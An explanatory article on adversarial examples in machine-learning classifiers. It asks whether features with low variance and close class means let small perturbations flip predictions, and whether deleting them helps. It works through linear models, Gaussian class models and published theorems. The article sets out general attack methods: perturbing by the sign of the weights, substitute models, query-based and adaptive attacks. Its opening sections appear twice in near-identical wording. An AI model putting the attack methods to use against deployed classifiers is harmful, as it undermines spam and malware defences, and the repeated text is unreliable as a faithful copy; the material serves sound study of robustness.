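# Low-variance features and adversarial vulnerability: how they let small changes flip a classifier, and whether removing them helps

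## Features, classes and small perturbations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam or legitimate email, malicious or harmless apps, and handwritten 3s or 8s. With many classifiers that learn from labelled examples, an attacker can slightly alter a correctly classified input and get a different class back, even though a person would still put the altered input in its original class. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the alteration an adversarial perturbation. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early cases to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to construct such inputs for neural networks.

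Some explanations attribute adversarial vulnerability to the learning algorithm, and others to the data. In *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning* (2018), Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues proposed a data-based explanation, in which attackers exploit features that barely vary from input to input and have almost the same average in every class, but still influence the classifier's decision. *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), restated the claim as a finding about "features with small variance in both classes and means close to each other", and added domain knowledge to the ways of choosing which features to remove.

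### Two digits and a score

A feature is one measured quantity in the input. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits long used as practice material in this field, each image is 28 by 28 pixels and so has 784 features. Each feature is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink). For an Android app, a feature might be 1 if the app requests permission to read text messages and 0 if it doesn't.

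Suppose the task is to tell threes from eights. For each pixel, the class average is its mean brightness over all the images of one digit. On the right side of the image, the two digits curve in much the same way, so their averages nearly agree. The averages differ on the left, where an eight closes its loops and a three stays open. In the corners, both averages are close to zero because strokes rarely reach there.

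Variance measures how much a pixel's brightness differs among images of the same digit. It is the average squared distance of the pixel's values from their class average. Its square root, the standard deviation or spread, has the same units as brightness. A pixel with full ink in half the eights and none in the other half has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. A pixel near the corner with full ink in one image out of 10,000 has an average of 0.0001 and a spread of about 0.01.

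The simplest classifiers are linear. They multiply each feature x by a number w, its weight, and add up the products together with a constant offset b:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b

A positive score means "eight" and a negative score means "three". Training finds weights and an offset that put as many labelled examples as possible on the correct side of zero. A neural network has no single fixed weight for each pixel, but for small changes to a given image, the rate at which the score changes as a pixel brightens (the gradient) acts as that pixel's weight.

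Clean error is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets wrong. Attacked error is the share it gets wrong after an attacker has changed the images within an agreed limit, called the budget and written ε. Attacked error can be much higher than clean error. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a linear classifier to distinguish threes from sevens, with a clean error of 1.6%. When they allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.25, a quarter of the full range, the attacked error was 99%. People can easily read digits altered this much.

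In theory, an image counts towards the attacked error if any change within the budget would put its score on the wrong side of zero. An experimenter can count only the images for which a particular attack finds such a change, so the measured attacked error is a lower bound. A weak attack therefore makes a vulnerable classifier look more robust than it is.

### How large is a small change?

An attacker who adds a perturbation to an image changes many numbers at once, and there are several reasonable ways of boiling those changes down to a single size. Xiong and colleagues list four that are in common use. Their values for two different attacks on a 784-pixel image show how much hangs on the choice:

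| Way of measuring | Every pixel moves by 0.1 | Eight pixels move by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed (L0) | 784 | 8 |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | 78.4 | 8 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Largest change to any feature (L∞, the maximum norm) | 0.1 | 1 |

By straight-line distance the attacks are the same size. One leaves a faint haze over the whole image, while the other turns eight dots from black to white or back. An attack is dense if it changes every feature by a little, and a limit on the maximum norm is the natural budget for it. An attack is sparse if it changes a few features by any amount, and there the budget is the number of features. (NIST uses the same pair of words for attacks on video, where a dense attack alters every frame and a sparse one only a handful.)

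Neither budget suits every kind of data. Some features are either 0 or 1, such as whether an app requests a permission, and an attacker can only flip them or leave them alone. Xiong and colleagues warn that the straight-line distance and the maximum norm therefore measure the threat poorly in malware detection. Most of the studies they surveyed experimented only on images.

Whether a feature counts as low-variance depends on the attacker's budget. A spread of 0.01 is small if the attacker may change the pixel by up to 0.1, but large if the limit is 0.0001. Izmailov and colleagues likewise speak of low variability relative to the magnitude of the attack, and "low-variance" has the same meaning here.

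### What the attacker knows

Researchers usually assume a white-box attack, which NIST defines as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the design of the model. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers make the assumption to test a system against the worst case.

An attacker needs only the weights to find the most effective perturbation against a linear classifier. To push an eight towards "three", the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, each by ε. No other change within the same maximum-norm budget lowers the score further. An attacker who doesn't know the weights might instead move each pixel up or down by ε at random. If all 784 weights are equally large, most of these random changes cancel, and their typical effect on the score is smaller by a factor of 28, the square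 root of 784. That is why a classifier can still label images correctly under ordinary noise far stronger than the perturbation that makes it fail.

Keeping the weights secret helps less than this comparison suggests. An attacker can train a substitute model, find a perturbation that fools it, and use the same perturbation on the real target, which often works. Other attackers query the target directly and use its answers to find a perturbation. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

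An attacker with full knowledge also knows about any defence. An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind, and NIST describes a history of published defences that looked sound against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. In one exercise, researchers got around 13 of them. If the defence deletes features, the adaptive attacker knows which features are left and targets those.

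### The two-class model

Much of the theory assumes a deliberately simple model of the data, with two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1. Each feature follows a normal distribution with average +m in the first class and −m in the second, and the same spread s in both. Within each class the features are independent, so knowing one pixel's value doesn't help predict another's. Placing the averages at +m and −m loses no generality, because subtracting the midpoint from any feature puts them there. The half-gap m, which is half the distance between the class averages, and the spread s may both differ from feature to feature.

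Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used a version of this model in which nearly all the features have s = 1 and the same small half-gap. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, uses a more general form in which features may vary together, and gives the weights that make the fewest clean errors. When the features are independent, the formula for these weights reduces to w = m/s² for each feature.

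With a single feature, the clean error depends only on the ratio of m to s. If m equals s, a classifier that uses the sign of the feature misclassifies 16% of inputs. If m is a tenth of s, the bell curves overlap almost completely and the error is 46%, hardly better than guessing.

Tsipras and colleagues point out that shifting a feature by 2m in the right direction gives it exactly the distribution it would have in the other class. Whether an attacker can make that shift depends on m and the budget ε, not on the spread s. "Class averages close together" can therefore mean close compared with the spread, which makes the feature uninformative, or close compared with the budget, which lets an attacker make the feature look as if it came from the other class.

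A feature can separate two classes well even when the gap between their means is small compared with the change an attacker can make. Suppose the feature is normally distributed with mean m in one class and −m in the other, and standard deviation s in both. If m and s are both 0.01, the feature alone classifies 84% of clean examples correctly. An attacker who can change it by up to ε = 0.1 needs only a fifth of that to shift each class's mean to the other's. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) is the best-known argument that real image datasets contain many such features, which are highly predictive but invisible to people.

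## Features, classes and small perturbations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email, malicious and harmless apps, or handwritten 3s and 8s. For many classifiers that learn from labelled examples, an attacker can slightly alter a correctly classified input and get a different class back, even though a person would still put it in the original class. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the alteration an adversarial perturbation. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early cases to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to construct adversarial examples for neural networks.

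Explanations of adversarial vulnerability differ on whether it comes from the learning algorithm or the data. Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues proposed a data-based explanation in *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning* (2018). They argued that attackers exploit features that barely vary from input to input and have almost the same average in every class, but still influence the classifier's decision. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues restated this claim in *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of 77 papers, as a finding about "features with small variance in both classes and means close to each other". They also added domain knowledge to the ways of choosing which features to remove.

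### Two digits and a score

A feature is one measured quantity in the input. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits long used as practice material in this field, each feature is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink). Each image is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, so it has 784 features. For a phone app, a feature might record whether the app requests permission to read text messages, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

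Suppose the task is to tell threes from eights. A pixel's class average is its mean brightness over all the images of one digit, so each pixel has one average for threes and one for eights. The two averages nearly agree on the right side of the image, where the digits curve similarly. They differ on the left, where an eight closes its loops and a three stays open. In the corners both are close to zero, because hardly anyone writes there.

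A pixel's variance measures how much its brightness differs among images of the same digit. It is the average squared distance of the pixel's values from their class average. Its square root, the standard deviation or spread, has the same units as brightness. A pixel with full ink in half the eights and none in the other half has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. A pixel near the corner with full ink in one image out of 10,000 has an average of 0.0001 and a spread of about 0.01.

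The simplest classifiers are linear. They multiply each feature x by a number w, its weight, and add up the products together with a constant offset b:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b

A positive score means "eight" and a negative score means "three". Training means finding weights and an offset that put the scores of as many labelled examples as possible on the correct side of zero. A neural network has no single fixed weight for each pixel, but around any given image, its score changes at some rate as one pixel brightens. For small changes, that rate (the gradient) acts as the pixel's weight.

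Clean error is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets wrong. Attacked error is the share it gets wrong after an attacker has changed the images within a set limit, called the budget and written ε. The two can differ greatly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a linear classifier on threes and sevens, and its clean error was 1.6%. When they let every pixel change by up to a quarter of its full range (ε = 0.25), the attacked error was 99%, although people can easily read digits altered that much.

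In theoretical work, an image counts towards the attacked error if any change within the budget would put its score on the wrong side of zero. An experimenter can count only the images for which a particular attack finds such a change. The measured attacked error is therefore a lower bound on the true one, and a weak attack can make a vulnerable classifier look robust.

### How large is a small change?

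An attacker who perturbs an image changes many numbers at once, and there are several reasonable ways of boiling those changes down to a single size. Xiong and colleagues describe four. Their values for two different attacks on a 784-pixel image show how much hangs on the choice:

| Way of measuring | Every pixel moves by 0.1 | Eight pixels move by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed (L0) | 784 | 8 |
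| Sum of all changes (L1) | 78.4 | 8 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Largest change to any feature (L∞, the maximum norm) | 0.1 | 1 |

By straight-line distance the attacks are the same size. One leaves a faint haze over the whole image, while the other turns eight dots from black to white or back. An attack is dense if it changes every feature by a little, and a limit on the maximum norm is the natural budget for it. An attack is sparse if it changes a few features by any amount, and there the budget is the number of features. (NIST uses the same pair of words for attacks on video, where a dense attack alters every frame and a sparse one only a small number.)

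Neither budget suits every kind of data. An app either requests a permission or doesn't, so that feature is 1 or 0. An attacker flips some of these features and leaves the rest alone. Xiong and colleagues warn that the straight-line distance and the maximum norm therefore measure the threat poorly in malware detection. They also found that most of the work they surveyed used only images in its experiments.

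Whether a feature counts as low-variance depends on the attacker's budget. A spread of 0.01 is small if the attacker may move the pixel by 0.1, but large if the attacker may move it by only 0.0001. Izmailov and colleagues likewise describe low variability relative to the magnitude of the attack.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers usually assume a white-box attack, which NIST defines as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the design of the model. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption lets researchers test a system against the worst case.

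An attacker who knows a linear classifier's weights can push an eight towards "three" by darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one, each by ε. No other change of at most ε per pixel lowers the score further. If an attacker who doesn't know the weights moves each pixel up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel. With 784 weights of equal size, the typical effect on the score is 28 times smaller (the square root of 784). Training on random noise therefore gives little protection against an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained neural networks on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples with perturbations of the same size.

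Keeping the weights secret helps less than the coin-tossing comparison suggests. Attackers can train a substitute model, compute a perturbation against it and try that perturbation on the real target. They can also query the target directly and observe its answers; according to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attacker with full knowledge also knows about any defence. An adaptive attack is designed with that defence in mind. NIST describes a history of published defences that looked sound against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones. In one such exercise, researchers bypassed 13 of them. If the defence deletes features, the adaptive attacker knows which ones are left and targets those.

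### The two-class model

Much of the theory uses a simplified model of the data with two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each feature follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with average +m in the first class and −m in the second, and the same spread s in both. Within each class the features are independent, so knowing one pixel's value doesn't help predict another's. Subtracting the midpoint between a feature's two class averages always puts them at +m and −m, so this choice doesn't restrict the model. The half-gap m is half the distance between the class averages, and both m and s may differ from feature to feature.

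Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use a version of this model in which all features but one have s = 1 and the same small half-gap. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, uses a more general form in which features may be correlated, and gives the weights that make the fewest errors on clean inputs. When the features are independent, each feature's weight reduces to w = m/s².

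With a single feature, the clean error depends only on the ratio of m to s. If m equals s, a classifier that uses the sign of the feature misclassifies 16% of inputs. If m is a tenth of s, the bell curves overlap almost completely and the error is 46%, hardly better than guessing.

Tsipras and colleagues point out that shifting a feature by 2m in the right direction gives it exactly the distribution it would have in the other class. Whether an attacker can make that shift depends on m and ε, not on s. So "class averages close together" can mean close relative to the spread, which makes the feature uninformative, or close relative to ε, which lets the attacker shift the feature to the other class's distribution.

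A feature's class means can be close together relative to ε but not relative to its spread. Let m and s both be 0.01 and let ε be 0.1. The feature alone classifies 84% of clean data correctly, but an attacker can swap the class means by shifting the feature by 0.02, a fifth of ε. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) reports that standard datasets contain features of this kind, which are highly predictive yet imperceptible. A small spread does not by itself make a feature vulnerable. With m = 0.5 and s = 0.05, a feature separates the classes almost perfectly, and an attacker with ε = 0.1 has almost no effect on its accuracy.

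Real pixels don't fit the model. Most MNIST pixels are either inked or blank, so their values don't follow a bell curve. Neighbouring pixels tend to share the same stroke, and a pixel may vary much more among eights than among threes. Xiong and colleagues make the same criticism of the field as a whole, where most formal results rest on synthetic data with unrealistic assumptions. The model is useful for showing how a mechanism works, but only experiments can settle how much of the vulnerability in a real dataset comes from that mechanism.

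### Standardisation

Features often have very different scales, and many learning algorithms do badly unless the features are rescaled first. Standardisation, the usual remedy, subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over the whole training set, so that every feature has average 0 and variance 1. Izmailov and colleagues standardised their pixels, as did Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*.

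Once every feature has been rescaled to a variance of 1, the low-variance ones can only be identified from the original values. Any weakness they cause remains after rescaling. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel's brightness by 0.1. That is a shift of 0.2 standardised units for a pixel with a standard deviation of 0.5, but 10 units for the corner pixel, whose standard deviation is 0.01. If an experimenter sets the limit in standardised units instead, every feature can change by the same amount relative to its own variation, and a low original variance gives the attacker no special advantage. Two studies that both report ε = 0.1 may therefore be testing quite different perturbations if one uses original units and the other uses standardised units.

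The variance over the whole dataset is larger than the variance within a class, because it includes the distance between the classes. In the two-class model it equals s² + m², so a feature can have a small overall variance only if its spread s and its half-gap m are both small.

### The claim as four premises

With these terms in place, the claim of 2018 and 2023 comes apart into four statements, each of which could be true or false without the others:

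1. Classifiers give weight to low-variance features whose class averages lie close together.
2. Small changes to those features move the score far.
3. A small variance in one class alone is enough to cause harm, even when the class averages are well apart.
4. Deleting such features protects the classifier.

Izmailov and colleagues presented the first premise as likely, writing that a linear algorithm "would likely assign non-zero weights" to many such features. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), from the same year, gives some outside support for the first two premises. It found that layers of neural networks are vulnerable when they respond strongly to low-variance components of the data. The third premise covers a much wider set of features, including ones that separate the classes well and that a designer would want to keep.

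The fourth claim doesn't follow from the other three. An attacker who loses one set of features may do just as well with the rest, and if the deleted features carried information about the class, the error on unperturbed inputs goes up. The survey nonetheless recommends removing low-variance features to "improve robustness", using domain knowledge or an automated measure such as mutual information (how much a feature reveals about the class). Its source, the 2018 experiment, found that removing low-variability pixels alone "helps very little". Eight years later, Meymani and Razavi-Far still describe the effect of feature reduction on robustness, across different classifiers and attacks, as "insufficiently explored".

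## Why small variance and nearby class means let a small change flip the prediction

In the two-class model, the half-gap m determines whether a small perturbation can make a feature favor the wrong class, and the variance determines how strongly the feature then pushes the prediction toward that class.

### The best weights for clean inputs

Suppose a feature has the value x. The logarithm of a bell curve's height falls with the squared distance from its centre, divided by 2s². Subtracting the logarithm for the curve centred on −m from the one for the curve centred on +m gives the log-odds in favour of class +1:

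((x + m)² − (x − m)²) / 2s² = 2mx/s²

When features are independent, their log-odds add. The prediction depends only on the sign of the sum, so we can drop the factor of 2. This leaves a linear score with no offset, in which each feature has Kumano's weight, w = m/s². No classifier, even a nonlinear one, makes fewer errors on clean data of this kind.

The weight grows in proportion to m, but halving s quadruples it. This makes sense for clean data, because when a feature almost always stays close to its class average, even a slight shift towards the other class's average is strong evidence for that class.

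An input's margin is its score if it belongs to class +1, and the negative of its score if it belongs to class −1. A positive margin means a correct prediction. On average each feature adds w·m = m²/s² to the margin, and the variance of its contribution, w²s², is also m²/s². If T is the sum of m²/s² over all features, the margin has mean T and standard deviation √T. The clean error is therefore the probability that a normally distributed value falls at least √T standard deviations below its mean, which is 2.3% for T = 4 and 0.13% for T = 9.

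### What a dense attack takes away

A dense attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the margin. This costs each feature ε·w = εm/s², and its average contribution becomes

m²/s² − εm/s² = m(m − ε)/s²

The sign of this expression depends only on m and ε. After the attack, the feature still favours the correct class on average if ε is smaller than m, and the wrong class if ε is larger. The spread appears only in the denominator, so a smaller spread makes the contribution larger in either direction. When m is below ε, a feature with a large spread does little harm because it has little weight, but a feature with a small spread and the same half-gap can outweigh every other feature under the same attack.

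Small changes to many features can also add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that changing more features by the same small amount does not increase the perturbation's size in the maximum norm, but its effect on the score can grow in proportion to the number of features changed.

The attack lowers every margin by the same amount, so the attacked error reaches 50% when the total loss equals T. That happens at

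ε = (sum of w·m) / (sum of w)

which is the average half-gap, weighted by the classifier's own weights. Low-variance features have the largest weights for a given half-gap, so they dominate this average. If their half-gaps are small, they pull the tipping point down towards zero, however wide the gaps of the other features.

### A worked example

Suppose feature A has well-separated class averages and a moderate spread, and feature B has class averages that are close together and a very small spread. The attacker's budget is ε = 0.1.

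| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Half-gap m | 1 | 0.05 |
| Spread s | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Weight m/s² | 4 | 125 |
| Added to the average margin, m²/s² | 4 | 6.25 |
| Taken away by the attack, εm/s² | 0.4 | 12.5 |

With both features the average margin is 10.25 and its standard deviation is 3.2. The attack subtracts 12.9, which leaves an average margin of −2.65. The error rates follow from the bell curve:

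| Features used | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.07% | 80% |
| A alone | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| B alone | 0.6% | 99.4% |

B is the better feature on clean data, so a designer who looked only at clean error would keep B over A. But B also causes nearly all the vulnerability. Including it lowers the tipping point from 1 to 0.08, which is within the attacker's budget. Deleting B lowers the attacked error from 80% to 3.6% but makes clean errors 33 times as common.

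Changing B's spread while leaving everything else alone shows what the variance does:

| Spread of B | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 0.07% | 80% |

B has the same half-gap in every row, and the attacker can reverse it by the same amount. With a spread of 0.5, the reversal hardly matters because the classifier nearly ignores B, which is nearly useless. As the spread shrinks, B becomes more informative and the classifier relies on it more, so clean error falls and attacked error rises.

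Keeping B with a smaller weight would not help the classifier. Against a dense attack, a feature with a positive weight behaves as if its half-gap were m − ε. The best linear weights for attacked inputs are therefore (m − ε)/s² where m exceeds ε, and zero elsewhere. For this budget B's weight is zero, so no linear classifier has a lower attacked error than one that uses A alone. In the two-class model, deleting features can therefore be the best linear defence against a dense attack. Which features to delete depends on whether m exceeds ε, not on their variance.

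### When small variance makes a classifier more robust

If B's half-gap were 0.15, with its spread still 0.02, the two features together would have an attacked error of 0.2%, far lower than with A alone. With a half-gap of 0.1, the attack cancels B's average contribution but leaves its random variation in the score, and the attacked error is 25%. With the weights that are best for clean data, B helps against the attack only when its half-gap is above about 0.126. Beyond that point, reducing B's variance further lowers both the attacked error and the clean error.

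Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, prove a theorem along these lines. In their model every feature has the same spread, and the squares of the half-gaps average 1. A linear classifier takes its weights from the average of n labelled training examples, after reversing the sign of those from class −1. They compare two datasets that differ only in spread, which is s in one and νs in the other, with ν between 0 and 1. The upper bound on the attacked error for the less variable data is as low as the upper bound on the clean error for the more variable data, provided that

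ε ≤ (2√n − 1)(1 − ν) / (2√n + 4s)

With 100 training examples and s = 1, halving the spread allows a budget of about 0.40, and cutting it to a tenth allows 0.71. The result holds with probability close to 1 when there are many features.

The theorem compares upper bounds on error, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error. Here, though, the margin formula supports the conclusion. If every half-gap is 1 and the classifier knows the class averages exactly, the attacked error on the less variable data equals the clean error on the more variable data when ε = 1 − ν. Lee and colleagues' condition approaches the same value as n grows.

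Xiong and colleagues report this theorem directly after the claim of Izmailov and colleagues and join the two with "Similarly", although low variance makes a classifier robust in the theorem and vulnerable in the claim. The results differ because the theorem assumes two conditions that Feature B violates. The attacker's budget always stays below 1, the typical half-gap, so the attacker cannot reverse a typical feature. All features also have the same spread, so none can get an outsized weight by varying less than the others.

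A feature's spread in a limited training set can be much smaller than its spread among the inputs that the classifier will meet later. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a few weak features happen to look like strong ones in the sample, with well-separated averages and a small spread. Adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) then removes all weight from the remaining weak features, even though keeping some would make the score vary less on new data.

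### Many weak features instead of one

The same vulnerability can arise when no single feature has low variance. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the one strong feature equals the correct label with probability p, say 95%, and has the opposite sign otherwise. The d weak features all have a spread of 1 and the same half-gap, η.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature classifies only 51.2% of inputs correctly. The average of the weak features has the same half-gap of 0.03, but averaging cuts the spread to 1/√d = 0.01, so the average classifies 99.9% of inputs correctly. This makes the average a feature like B. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 toward the other class gives the average exactly the distribution it has in that class, and each shift is only 6% of the weak feature's own spread.

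Deleting low-variance features would achieve nothing here, because all 10,001 features have a variance of about 1. A filter would have to examine combinations of features and account for the attacker's budget, since the average has low variance relative to a dense attack but not relative to every kind of attack. A dense attacker, who changes every feature by ε, can move the average by ε. Someone who may change only ten features by 1 each can move it by no more than 0.001. By straight-line distance, the weak features vary equally in every direction, and changing each of them by 0.06 gives a perturbation of length 6.

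Tsipras and colleagues prove that in their model, once ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean error of δ has an attacked accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. When an input's strong feature has the wrong sign, an accurate classifier must usually overrule it and rely on the weak features. An attacker can take an input whose strong feature is correct and shift its weak features to the other class's distribution. The altered input then looks just like an input from the other class whose strong feature has the wrong sign, so the classifier usually overrules the strong feature and gets it wrong.

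A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs, for any attack budget below 1. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarially training a common type of linear model produces this classifier, while ordinary training on the same data gives more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack. They also found that linear classifiers trained on MNIST without adversarial training were robust when they used only pixels that correlate relatively well with the label. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Because this experiment selected pixels by their correlation with the label, it supports removing weak features more than removing low-variance ones.

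### A limit set by the distance between class means

The half-gaps also limit how robust any linear classifier can be, whatever its training method. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measured robustness as the average straight-line distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. For two equally common classes and a linear classifier with no offset, they proved that

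average distance ≤ ½ × (distance between the class means) + 2 × R × (clean error)

where R is the greatest length that any input can have.

The proof starts from an input's distance to the boundary, which is the size of its score divided by the length of the weight vector. If every prediction is correct, these distances average half the gap between the class means measured along the weight vector, which is at most half the full distance between the means. Misclassified inputs enter the average with the wrong sign, and the bound's second term corrects for them. A linear classifier with few errors on clean inputs must therefore be vulnerable if the class means are close together.

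Their illustration uses small square images that each contain one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. A small constant, a, is added to every pixel in the first class and subtracted from every pixel in the second. A linear classifier can't recognise the direction of a line, but it can classify every image correctly by adding up the pixels to detect the constant. With 25 pixels and a = 0.02, a perturbation of length 0.1 flips its prediction, and no error-free linear classifier is more robust. In the four-pixel version, a classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can detect the line's direction, and flipping its prediction takes a perturbation of length 0.71, however small a is.

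These images also have a combination of pixels that varies little, even though the individual pixels vary a lot. In the 25-pixel version, each pixel lies on the line in one image out of five, so its standard deviation is 0.4. The sum of all the pixels is the same for every image in a class, so its variance within the class is zero.

The variance does not appear in the bound. Fawzi and colleagues attribute nearby class means to large variation within classes. For example, when digits appear in many positions, the class averages blur and become more alike. They tested handwritten fours against fives, shifting each image slightly at random. A linear classifier did fairly well, but the average perturbation needed to flip its prediction was about a tenth of the average distance to the nearest image of the other digit. More flexible classifiers were more robust, but the experiment may overstate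 their advantage because the search doesn't always find the smallest perturbation for them.

For features A and B, the limit on the average distance is 1.001, half the distance between the class means, and nearly all of it comes from A. A classifier that uses only A has an average distance of about 1. One that uses both features, with the weights that are best on clean data, has an average distance of 0.08, because the very large weight on B turns the weight vector 85 degrees away from the line between the means. A single low-variance feature can therefore make an ordinary linear classifier vulnerable even when a robust one exists, whereas nearby class means limit the average distance for every linear classifier.

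Even without such a feature, robustness requires a much wider gap than accuracy does. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, derived exact error rates for straight-line attacks of length ε when all features have the same spread s. If D is half the distance between the class means, the best clean error depends on D/s, and the same classifier's error under attack depends on (D − ε)/s. With D/s = 3, the clean error is about 0.1%. Noise in d features has a typical length of s√d, so an attacker might well escape notice with a perturbation proportional to √d. With 361 features, s = 1 and D = 4, the formula gives a clean error of 0.003%. A perturbation of length 5.7 raises the error to 96%, although the noise has a typical length of 19.

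Shi and Ding also object to the usual definition of an adversarial example. An attacker who moves an input far enough along the line between the class means may turn it into a genuine member of the other class, and a classifier should then change its prediction. In one of their test images, only the brightness of the central cell indicates the class, and the perturbation visibly changes that cell. They propose a separate, tighter limit on movement along this line. Under that limit, useful robust linear classifiers exist at gap-to-spread ratios similar to those needed for accuracy, although finding them requires better training methods and human knowledge of the task. The objection hardly applies to feature B, because an attacker can reverse B while leaving A almost untouched, and a person who judges by A would still see the original class.

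### Useful non-robust features and the shape of the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* formally defines B's combination of properties for standardised features. A feature is useful if the average of its value multiplied by the label (+1 or −1) is positive. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive after the worst perturbation within the budget. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

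In the two-class model, a feature's usefulness is m/√(s² + m²), and under a dense attack it becomes (m − ε)/√(s² + m²). The attack lowers A's usefulness from 0.89 to 0.80 and B's from 0.93 to −0.93. Ordinary training does not favor A, because its objective does not include usefulness under attack.

The paper then analyses two normally distributed classes whose features may be correlated. The best clean classifier effectively measures each change relative to the data's own variation in that direction, so a step of 0.1 is large for B and small for A. An attacker with a straight-line budget pays the same price for a step in any direction. The paper traces vulnerability to this mismatch. Its first theorem considers an attacker who pays a penalty C for the size of the perturbation. If the features are independent, each adds the following amount to the classifier's loss:

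(Cs² / (Cs² − 1))² − 1

The formula holds only when Cs² is greater than 1, and the loss added by the attack grows without limit as Cs² falls towards 1. For a given total variance, the attack adds the least loss when all directions vary equally. For example, with C = 10 and two features whose variances sum to 2, it adds 0.47 if both variances are 1. If they are 1.8 and 0.2, it adds 3.12, almost all of it through the less variable feature.

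The half-gap m is missing from this formula because the loss measures how improbable an input is for its own class, regardless of which class the classifier would choose. Low variance can therefore raise the loss under attack even when the classes are far apart. For example, if m = 1, s = 0.05 and the attacker can move the feature by 0.1, the attack can push the value two standard deviations further from its class average. The loss rises steeply, but the value is still far from the other class, so the prediction stays the same. The theorem links uneven variance to a higher loss under attack, but whether the prediction flips still depends on the half-gap.

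According to a second theorem, an adversarially trained classifier learns the correct class averages but sets its weights as if every feature varied more than it does. The theorem adds the same term to each variance (1/λ in the paper's notation), so the relative increase is greatest for the least variable features. If that term is 0.01, the weight on B falls from 125 to 4.1, while the weight on A falls only from 4 to 3.7. The clean error is then about 1.7%, and the error under the dense attack of 0.1 is 4.6%. Adversarial training can thus protect the classifier nearly as well as deleting B, without anyone having to identify B first. The theorem covers sufficiently small attack budgets measured in straight-line distance, and it relies on an approximation that becomes exact as the number of features grows.

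The paper presents useful non-robust features as only one cause of adversarial examples, and cites work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit them. It also acknowledges that its formal definition of these features is broader than intended, since it includes a robust feature mixed with a useless one that an attacker can easily change.

Some datasets with such features allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, unlike the model of Tsipras and colleagues, which forces a choice between the two. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes data on which many classifiers make no errors on unperturbed inputs. Standard training selects one that is not robust, while adversarial training finds one that also makes no errors under attack.

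## Why classifiers give weight to features that carry no information

Feature B has a large weight because it predicts the class well on clean data. A feature with the same average in both classes predicts nothing, so its best weight, m/s², is zero. Classifiers still give such features some weight because training estimates the class averages from a limited sample, and the two estimates are almost never equal.

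### Chance differences in the training data

Suppose the training set has n examples, half from each class. The average of n/2 values with spread s typically misses the true average by s/√(n/2). The estimated half-gap is half the difference between two such averages, so its typical error is s/√n. If the true half-gap is zero, the estimate consists entirely of this error, and the formula for the weight gives a typical size of

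(s/√n) / s² = 1/(s√n)

with a random sign. A smaller spread reduces the estimated half-gap, but the formula then divides by the variance, which shrinks faster. The weight therefore grows as the feature varies less.

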